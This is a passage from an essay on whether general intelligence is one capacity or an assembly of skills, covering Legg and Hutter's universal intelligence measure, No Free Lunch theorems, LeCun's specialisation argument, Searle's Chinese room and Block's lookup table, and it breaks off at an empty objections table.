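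Ruthenis gave a more testable answer when asked what the world would look like if there were no threshold. Animals would have ways of thinking that people could never follow. An octopus, for example, would regularly carry out some sequence of actions that benefited it, and no biologist would ever work out why. But people seem able to make sense of any animal's behaviour. Cfoster0 thought patient investigation would explain this equally well, because anything that works reliably has a mechanism, and people, who did not start out understanding the world, have used language and instruments to uncover mechanisms piece by piece.

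Peter McCluskey, another commenter, cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work as evidence that people developed their capacity for abstract thought gradually, as inventions such as writing extended what they could model. McCluskey found that treating general intelligence as something one either has or lacks made him alternate between two odd conclusions, that people don't have it and that most animals and language models do.

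One commenter offered a compromise, in which ability might grow like the sum 1 + r + r² + r³ and so on, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is less than 1. The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when r is 0.8, 10 when r is 0.9, and infinite when r reaches 1. Steady improvements would likewise produce larger and larger returns until they set off runaway growth, as in a nuclear chain reaction. There would still be a real threshold, but systems below it would already be very useful, which Ruthenis denies.

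That denial is now the part of the theory most open to challenge. Ruthenis wrote that a system without general intelligence would not contribute new results to research, and took the absence of scientific breakthroughs by language models as some evidence that they lacked it. Ruthenis put the chance that GPT-4 had general intelligence at under 2%. Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (March 2025) predicted that no known line of progress would lead to AGI. That September, in a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis was surer than ever that language models would not reach AGI, but gave about a 20% chance to a group of outcomes in which they transform or destroy the world anyway.

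Since then AI has produced new mathematics. By the middle of 2026 it had proved dozens of specialised theorems, and Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) therefore revisited a January forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed by September. So either systems without general intelligence can make discoveries, or language models have acquired it, perhaps through a design change that Ruthenis had thought necessary. Ruthenis could say that these proofs only recombine known concepts, and that the real test is inventing a new field of science. But if a system can settle famous open problems without general intelligence, the property matters much less than the theory claimed. ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with unfamiliar rules, more directly tests the ability to learn something new.

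### Universal intelligence

A mathematical definition of intelligence avoids having to decide where the line is. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

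- π is the agent, meaning anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far. It could be a program or a person at a keyboard.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
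- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This quantity is called Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), the agent's universal intelligence, is the sum of its weighted rewards.

The set of environments is infinite, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on this principle too. The expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 next.

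Suppose only two environments existed. In one, the agent has two buttons and earns a reward each time it switches buttons. The other is chess. The complexities and rewards below are made up, and a real description of chess would be far longer than the 10 bits assumed here.

| Environment | Complexity K | Weight | Reward V, chess program | Reward V, simple learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
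| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| **Universal intelligence Υ** | | | about 0.001 | 0.1 |

The chess program plays perfectly but scores only about a hundredth as high as the learner, which can't play chess. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that only keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards.

The formula puts every agent on one scale, which supports the idea that intelligence is a single property. The scale runs from a program that acts at random up to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No point on the scale marks where general intelligence begins, so the formula doesn't support the idea that an agent either has general intelligence or lacks it.

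Even the support for "single" extends only to measuring intelligence on one dimension. Υ is a weighted sum, so an agent's score need not have a single cause. Legg and Hutter deliberately ignore the agent's internal workings, so a gigantic table of prepared answers, or a large collection of narrow programs with something to switch between them, would score highly if it performed well enough. Their definition is therefore compatible with the assembly view. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) also describes general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and argues from this that it is not a unified capacity.

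The formula also can't give an agent's exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Joel Veness (2011) say the definition's major downside is that one can't apply it directly to real agents. Approximations are possible, but judging by AIXI, the ideal seems to be a poor guide to engineering. As cfoster0 told Ruthenis, AIXI already plans with every possible concept, and practical versions of it have brought small gains compared with other improvements in AI.

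The more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a chosen "reference machine", a simple theoretical computer. Switching to another machine changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a 7-bit change can multiply a weight by 128. If chess took 3 bits to describe on the reference machine and the buttons took 10, the chess program in the table would score 0.125 and the learner about 0.0008.

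Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Eight years later, Jan Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without some restriction on the machine, the choice can drastically change an agent's score. They describe an environment that gives the maximum reward forever unless the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, in which case it gives no reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment nearly all the weight, and on that machine AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, scores close to zero. By a similar construction, an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the top score.

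These machines are plainly unnatural, but Leike and Hutter found no satisfactory way to define a natural one. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) still describes the choice of machine as "highly nontrivial". *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Using a natural machine would not change this. The single number therefore depends partly on decisions about what to count, as the result of an ordinary exam does.

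### Who chooses the subtasks

The single-capacity view's main objection to the assembly view is that learning many separate tasks does not prepare a system for new ones. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes from home to the hardware store, the grocery store and the office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on the routes she knows, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid the rush hour, and perhaps even plan the streets of another town. The assembly view in effect proposes to keep adding to Alice's routes. Even if she memorised every trip anyone in the town had ever made, those routes would not help her use a new bridge.

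The housing analyst's ten subtasks likewise record what an analyst found necessary on earlier reports. When the definition of rent changes, the analyst adds an eleventh subtask, converting the old figures to match the new definition. Nobody could have automated that subtask in advance, because it did not exist until the analyst saw the need for it. The objection is that the list omits the capacity to see what is needed and so decide what the subtasks are, even though the analyst used that capacity to produce the list.

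Cfoster0 pointed out that logic, planning, strategy games, language and art each once seemed to require some core of generality, but that engineers later broke each one down. Ruthenis replied that general intelligence is the process that comes up with such solutions systematically. For most of the history of AI, researchers supplied that process themselves, deciding, for example, that chess was worth automating and what would count as success. Their successes therefore show that the products of general intelligence can be separated, but not whether the process can be.

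A defender of the assembly view will answer that choosing subtasks can itself be a subtask. One program could compare the notes for each new dataset with those for the previous version, a second could propose responses to any differences, and a third could rank the proposals. This doesn't require an endless series of choosers, each started by another, because a fixed loop can run the same chooser after every step. Today's AI agents work roughly this way, with software that gives the model the latest result and prompts it to choose the next step.

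This shows that choosing the next subtask can be one component of a larger system. But in most such agents, the model that chooses the subtasks also carries them out, so someone who holds the single-capacity view can say that the builders have simply given the general capacity the name "planning". People who think choosing subtasks is one more skill expect a chooser built for housing reports to need substantial rebuilding before it can run a hospital ward or a criminal defence, while people who hold the single-capacity view expect it to need little more than the relevant facts.

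## The case that no mind is general, humans included

People on both sides of that dispute take humans as the standard example of a general mind, and disagree about what makes them general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, deny that humans are general in the first place. The best known of the four authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. They defend five positions:

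1. Human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way.
2. An intelligence can be extremely useful without being general.
3. Neither industry nor academia agrees on what AGI means.
4. The existing definitions of AGI are inadequate.
5. Researchers should aim instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which is about how fast a system can learn new tasks.

On this view, evolution equipped people for the tasks that mattered to their survival. People can't perceive what they are unable to do, so they mistake those tasks for all possible tasks. Humans are often called general because an educated adult can do many different things, from planning a trip to recognising a face, or because people can specialise in almost anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons are circular, because people who give them define generality by what humans do and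 then conclude that humans have it.

### Chess and Moravec's paradox

Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever. Carlsen shows how far a human can adapt to chess, yet writing a program that plays much better is no longer difficult. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, who are all bad at it. LeCun says this is because strong play requires searching a huge tree of possible moves, and people don't have the memory for it. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he argues that if people had general intelligence, nobody could buy a $30 gadget that beats them at chess.

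But the gadget is as narrow as a pocket calculator, and its victory is evidence of performance rather than generality. Chess supports a conclusion about generality only if we also assume that a mind must do its tasks well by some absolute standard to be general. Goldfeder and colleagues seem to assume this, since they object that people can't adapt "at a high level" to tasks outside the range that evolution selected for.

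The limits of that range are unclear. If it includes proving theorems and building submarines, it is so wide that calling people specialists means little. If it doesn't, people have learned to do such tasks anyway, though perhaps less well than a machine could.

The paper also relies on Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He attributed this to natural selection, which had refined perception and movement over a very long time, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Seeing and walking feel easy because people are very well equipped for them, and Goldfeder and colleagues take this as a sign of specialisation.

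The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox is true. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he objects that nobody has tested it, and that it reflects what AI researchers find worth working on. Researchers have little reason to study tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and may avoid tasks that are too hard for both. The tasks they do discuss would then fit the paradox even if there were no general pattern. Conversation was a good example of something easy for people and hard for computers until language models learned it.

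Even if Moravec's paradox is right, it shows only that different things are hard for people and for computers. A mind could have an enormous range of abilities, and chess could still be harder for it than for a computer.

### General or universal

LeCun had made the same argument in December 2025 on *The Information Bottleneck*, a podcast hosted by Roush and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, who is another of the paper's authors. He called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". His reason, quoted in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), is that people are general "in all of the problems that we can imagine" but there are many they can't imagine. Chess is a poor example of this, since people can imagine it.

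Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which covers every environment a computer could simulate, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in what it is learning. But he argued that a general architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, just as a Turing machine can compute it. He considered brains and today's foundation models approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

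Goldfeder and colleagues replied that they had not confused the two kinds of intelligence, because they think people have neither. They find it far from obvious that brains are approximately Turing-complete. Even if brains are, they argue, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Some arithmetic supports the claim that no mind is general. If houses differ in a hundred yes-or-no features, there are about 10³⁰ possible kinds of house. An arbitrary rule for sorting them into two groups would be a list with an entry for every kind, which no brain could store. But almost all such rules have no pattern and nobody would have a reason to learn them, so a mind with this limit could still learn nearly everything anyone cares about.

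Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is also weak. As cfoster0 pointed out to Ruthenis, very simple systems can be Turing-complete. An old laptop is an approximate Turing machine in the same sense, and it has no general intelligence until someone writes the right program for it. Being able to run any program is different from being able to find one that solves a given problem. Chess, science and aircraft are better evidence for Hassabis, because they show that people found solutions to problems far from those their ancestors faced.

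The two sides therefore disagree less than their language suggests. Hassabis had already conceded that finite systems specialise, and LeCun told Manyika there was "no question" that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. One commenter in an earlier forum discussion, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, suggested that a reasonable version of LeCun's complaint would be only about terminology. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that terminology matters greatly when it sets the goal of a field. If researchers believe that humans are general, they will define success as imitating humans and overlook useful things that humans can't do.

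### The No Free Lunch theorem

LeCun and the paper also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorems, mathematical results from the 1990s. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) state a simple version in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. A learner sees the correct labels for some cases and has to guess the rest. If every possible rule for labelling the cases is equally likely, then on average every learner does exactly as well on the unseen cases as random guessing.

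The smallest interesting case has three inputs. Suppose a housing analyst wants to know whether the rent figures for three regions use the new official definition of rent. Eight patterns of answers are possible:

| Pattern | North | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | no |
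| 7 | no | no | yes |
| 8 | no | no | no |

The analyst checks North and East and finds that both use the new definition. That leaves only patterns 1 and 2, and West uses the new definition in only one of them. If all eight patterns were equally likely to begin with, the chance that West uses it is still 50%, so guessing that West matches the others does no better on average than guessing the opposite. The same is true whatever the analyst finds in North and East, because the two remaining patterns always differ on West.

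More evidence doesn't help with prediction if every sequence of observations is equally likely. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the sky has been blue for a thousand years, but under this assumption it is just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

The result therefore depends on treating all patterns as equally likely, but a real statistics office usually changes its definition everywhere at once. Suppose patterns 1 and 8, where all three regions agree, have a 35% chance each, and the other six have 5% each. After two yeses, the chance of a third is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.05), or 87.5%. An analyst who predicts that West will match North and East when they agree, and tosses a coin when they don't, will be right 80% of the time. If the analyst instead predicts that West will differ when they agree, and still tosses a coin when they don't, that falls to 20%.

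This would not help a general learner much if each subject had its own unrelated kind of pattern. Lattimore and Hutter argue that a preference for simple rules is useful for structured problems in any subject. They prove that this preference gives some advantage over guessing if simpler rules are more likely to be true, although they call this result "extremely weak".

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add evidence that real problems share this kind of structure. Of all possible lists of yes-or-no labels of a given length, fewer than one in 500 can be compressed by ten bits or more, but labels in real datasets usually compress far more than that. In one experiment, the researchers rearranged tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into pictures, then trained image-recognition networks on them. The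 pictures had no visual structure, but the networks found enough pattern in the labels for the researchers to prove that the networks would do well on new data. GPT-3 also assigned much higher probability to simple number sequences, as did untrained language models with random weights.

Goldblum and colleagues also studied a learner that tests many specialised methods on data held back from training and keeps whichever does best. Choosing among even a large number of methods reduced accuracy only slightly. The program picked the method itself, although people often cite the theorem to argue that a human expert must do this for each problem.

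However, LeCun is right that no learner can be good at everything. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) presents versions of the no-free-lunch theorem in which every learner fails at some tasks that other learners can master, without averaging over equally likely rules. But general intelligence, as most people use the term, requires only competence at a very wide range of tasks, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

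A general learner can also have blind spots because of the examples it has seen. Lattimore and Hutter describe the sixteen four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111, each labelled with its own first digit. A learner that prefers simple rules, and has seen only the eight strings that start with 0, will probably conclude that the label is always 0 and so mislabel all eight strings that start with 1. A random sample of the sixteen would probably have revealed the real rule. A blind spot of this kind is not evidence that the learner was built for a special purpose.

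### Specialisation and adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy, saying that a system that divides a finite amount among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is a different argument, because the theorem would hold even if energy were unlimited, while the energy argument assumes that effort spent on one task does little for the others. They accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but note that it can also hurt when the tasks compete for the same parts of a network. They say the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry, and cite AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains by concentrating on protein structures.

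They find the same trade-off in biology, where an animal that can live in many environments is rarely the best adapted to any of them. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to similar arguments, contends that the trade-offs that limit evolved brains need not limit artificial minds. A brain must fit in a skull and run on food, whereas a company can add computers. General-purpose models can also do very specialised work. GPT-6 Astra, for example, formalised OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Specialisation may still give the best results for a given cost, but breadth has been less of a handicap than the slogan suggests.

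The paper's alternative to AGI is a system that can adapt to outperform people at anything they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. Researchers would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. Goldfeder and colleagues reject checklists of abilities because the number of possible skills has no practical limit. They object to OpenAI's charter definition for the same reason, saying it would require tests on an ever-growing set of tasks.

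Their own proposal has a similar problem, because someone still has to choose the tasks on which to measure the speed of learning, and the paper leaves open which tasks count as useful. The proposal also resembles definitions of AGI based on learning, such as Shanahan's, but it sets a higher standard and avoids the word "general".

The slogan about proteins and laundry seems to call for many separate systems, but the definition describes a single system that can adapt to anything. The two could be compatible if one learning process produced a separate specialist for each task. Drexler's development services work roughly this way, which leaves open the same question of whether the process that makes the specialists is a general capacity.

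### Minds that don't fit on one line

A related argument is about comparing minds. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the common picture of AI progress as movement along a line, from narrow systems through human level to superintelligence. They make several objections to using human level as a point on that line:

- The standard keeps changing. Chess counted as a pinnacle of intellect until a machine mastered it.
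- No correct way exists to weigh strengths against weaknesses.
- It is arbitrary to choose humans. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, and nobody uses them as the standard.

A ranking of overall ability can depend on how much weight each skill gets. Suppose, with made-up scores, that a program gets 95 for handling data, 60 for prose and 40 for judgment, and an analyst gets 60, 70 and 80. With equal weights, the analyst wins by 70 to 65. If data counts double, the program wins by 72.5 to 67.5, though neither one's abilities have changed.

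Chilson and Schwitzgebel would worry less about this if one underlying ability explained performance on all the tasks, but they doubt that one does. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, yet there is no obvious reason to group it with solving verbal puzzles. On their account, general intelligence comes in degrees along many dimensions, and humans are limited too, since almost all human plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. The writer Kevin Kelly (2017) had made a similar argument about animals, in a passage that The New Atlantis quotes, pointing out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence.

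Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and surprisingly bad at others. For example, researchers can make an image classifier mistake a strawberry for a poodle by altering the picture in ways people can't see. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI has the other abilities that tend to go with high scores in people.

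The argument works well against precise rankings, but it doesn't make every comparison meaningless. A system that is better than another at every task ranks higher whatever the weights. Kelly therefore went too far when he called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, found his case against superhuman AI unconvincing. Weights also matter less if abilities tend to rise and fall together, which is an empirical question.

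A system can also be called "general" without assuming that generality is a single capacity. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a model's generality as its average performance over a range of tasks, and argue that there is no need to assume an inner intelligence that produces it. They imagine three engineers building robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot for all three sports and succeeds. The second trains one only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third tries to give a robot a single "athletic intelligence" and also fails, because the sports have incompatible demands.

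The example shows that the definition makes sense, but Dhar and colleagues imagined the last robot's failure rather than observed it. They also imagined that the successful robot learns a representation that transfers flexibly to all three sports. Someone who holds the single-capacity view could call that representation athletic intelligence.

### A finite target for assembly

If people are bundles of specialised abilities, the assembly view is easier to defend, because human-level AI doesn't require a universal learner. The parts together need to cover only the abilities people have, and a finite brain can hold only a limited number of them. Goldfeder and colleagues describe the brain as "a system of systems" and recommend building the strongest available specialists and combining them where necessary.

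But a finite set of abilities can produce an unlimited number of skills, just as a few rules of arithmetic are enough for any sum. Goldfeder and colleagues in effect accept this when they say that people have an incredible ability to adapt and that no list of skills could ever be complete. So the target is finite only if engineers count the brain's mechanisms, such as those for memory, vision and learning. The assembly view proposes to automate subtasks instead, and those mechanisms let people learn an unlimited number of them.

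The ability to learn new subtasks would therefore have to be one of the parts. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, this ability works well for the kinds of things people learn and poorly for others, so it should be easier to build than a universal learner. It may still be hard to describe, because, as Minsky remarked, people are least aware of what their minds do best. The analyst who noticed the new definition of rent might say only that the figures looked wrong, which is too little detail for an engineer to reproduce the skill.

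## The objection that such systems lack true intelligence

Suppose engineers managed to reproduce even that skill, and a system wrote housing reports as good as the analyst's. Many people would still deny that the system was truly intelligent. They might mean any of three things:

- *No understanding:* the words mean nothing to the system, or it has no experiences at all.
- *Wrong process:* the system gets right answers in a way that doesn't count as thinking, for example by copying them.
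- *Brittleness:* the system does well under familiar conditions but will fail when they change.

Of these, only brittleness is a prediction about what the system will do. A system that lacked understanding, or worked by copying, could still produce the same report as the analyst. People often treat the three as one objection. Someone who says that a language model "just predicts the next word" usually wants the listener to conclude that the model understands nothing and will soon make a foolish mistake, but the phrase only describes a process, and each conclusion needs its own argument.

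### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that running a program can never be enough for understanding. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention whether he did. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" said the program literally understood the story.

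Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in two more batches, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing certain symbols back. Unknown to Searle, they call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers. Eventually his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, which he does understand. With the Chinese, he does everything a computer would do if it ran the rules as a program, but he understands none of the writing. He concludes that the computer doesn't understand the story either, and that a better program wouldn't help, because he could also follow that one without understanding the story.

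The systems reply is that Searle is only one component of the room, along with the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Some defenders suggest that a separate Chinese subsystem has formed inside him. Searle replies that his English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one has only rules about which squiggle follows which.

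Memorising the rules doesn't settle the question, though. If the man is asked in Chinese whether he understands Chinese, he will say yes, as a native speaker would, but if he is asked in English he will say no. Searle treats the English answer as the true one. A defender of the systems reply thinks the English speaker can't know, just as Minsky's Builder puts up a tower without knowing what a tower is. Searle objects that this begs the question, since the only reason to believe in a Chinese-speaking subsystem is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. That is fair, but his own argument depends on its being obvious that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and it isn't obvious to people who think the brain is also made of parts that understand nothing.

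Searle thought that the brain was a machine, and that another machine could think if it had the brain's causal powers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates his narrow conclusion, that a program may make a computer appear to understand when it doesn't, from a broader one, that human minds are not computer-like systems. Neither conclusion implies that a computer will make mistakes, because Searle assumes from the start that its answers are perfect. Even if he is right, a program could write the analyst's report, including every caveat about the rent figures.

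### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a paper from 1981, was more concerned with how a machine gets its answers. He wanted to refute the idea that intelligence simply is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, which is a tidied-up version of the Turing test. He described a machine that has this capacity and works as follows:

1. Consider every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of strings is finite too.
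2. A very large team picks out the strings that read as conversations in which one side's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might choose what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The machine stores these strings. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
4. When the judge responds, the machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types the fourth. It goes on like this for an hour.

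The machine's replies are always sensible, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of the pun. Two systems could therefore behave the same way but differ in whether they are intelligent, because of how they produce the behaviour.

Nobody could build this machine. Block starts from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block also mentions a smaller version, which stores a branching tree with one reply to each thing the judge might say. The number of branches then depends only on the judge's 50 sentences, but it is still 10⁷⁵⁰. Even a chat in which the judge typed five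 sentences would need 10⁷⁵ branches, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. The claim that intelligence just means the capacity for sensible replies is about a concept, so one conceivable exception refutes it. He also considers changing the definition to exclude machines that need such an explosion of cases, but points out that this would already make intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the machine.

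This is a good argument against defining intelligence by behaviour. But employers and engineers mostly use behaviour as evidence, and for them the size of the table matters. No real machine could store all the replies, so one that replies sensibly to whatever people ask must be working many of them out. Longer and more varied conversations give stronger evidence that it is doing so.

Simpler tricks can pass easier tests. Block describes a player who takes on two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He also describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, about two hundred lines long, that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and fooled people in short conversations. An AI system trained on a test's answers would be a modern case. If the analyst's institute tested a checking program on last year's report, the program's training data might include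 the published corrections. Planting new errors in the report would be a better test.

Block thinks that Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could be intelligent, and that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami replies that the lookup machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. One difference in behaviour might be that a table compiled last year couldn't discuss this morning's rent figures. Block answers that someone can be intelligent without knowing anything about current events.

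### LeCun's claim that current AI is not intelligent

Yann LeCun said in 2026 that current language models are not intelligent. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) reports his argument that real intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, not in accumulated knowledge or learned skills. He cited a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know."

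LeCun has given several reasons for thinking that language models lack true intelligence. At a summit in India in February, covered in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026), he said that outside narrow domains they largely work as advanced information retrieval systems. He asked why machines could pass the bar exam and win mathematical olympiads when no self-driving car could learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can. In July, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than even the largest chatbot learns from everything written on the internet. His company, AMI, is building "world models", which are meant to understand the physical world the way a child or an animal does.

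In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Elon Musk said this showed that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun answered that there was still no "level-5" autonomous driving, meaning cars that drive themselves anywhere in any conditions, and no robot that came close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes one person who pointed out that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and another who pointed out that self-driving cars already carry paying customers.

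The proof is hard to reconcile with the description of language models as information retrieval, since nobody had proved the theorem before. LeCun could reply that mathematics is one of the narrow domains he exempted, because a system can practise on endless problems and a computer can check the results. Whether the proof meets his standard for intelligence then depends on whether a "new problem" means a new theorem or a new kind of work.

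Driving is better evidence that machines learn some physical skills much less efficiently than people do, but the housing analyst's job doesn't involve driving. For that job, the prediction to check is that a system will mishandle something its training didn't cover. Researchers try to measure this by testing systems on unfamiliar tasks.

### The AI effect

Someone who responds to a famous proof by asking about cars may seem to be changing the test. The AI effect is people's tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it. Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" in the 2004 edition of *Machines Who Think*, a history of AI. The effect leaves the field with only its unsolved problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly observed in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they often call it just computation.

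Chess is the usual example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalled the passage when Deep Blue was in the news. In 1996, after Deep Blue won the opening game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, The Spokesman-Review quoted Hofstadter as saying, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Deep Blue won a match the next year, and the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, noticed that many people were rushing to say it was not actually intelligent.

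Hofstadter's change of mind may have been a correction, though it looks like the AI effect. He had believed that nothing could play chess at the highest level without general intelligence. That belief was natural while every strong chess player was a person, with a person's other abilities. Deep Blue was a counterexample, because it beat Kasparov but could not talk about poetry. It would have been odder to keep the belief and conclude that Deep Blue was generally intelligent.

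A correction should leave something testable. Hofstadter could point to conversation as an ability that Deep Blue lacked, but language models have since acquired it. Anyone who now drops conversation from the test as well should explain what it was supposed to indicate and show that the new systems lack that. Otherwise "intelligence" comes to mean whatever machines can't do yet, and no machine could ever qualify. LeCun meets this standard fairly well because he was already asking about 20-hour driving lessons nine months before the Riemann proof.

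### Chen and colleagues' case for human-level AI

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and machine learning, argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. They used a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that they don't require perfection or mastery of every field, which no person has, and that they don't require a system to work like a human mind or surpass people.

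Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires adequate conversation. In a March 2025 study, judges identified the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. In February, they credited the best models with the first two tiers. The Riemann proof has since added evidence of the kind the third requires.

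They also answer a range of objections. Readers quote and dispute several of these in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

| Objection to language models | Answer from Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
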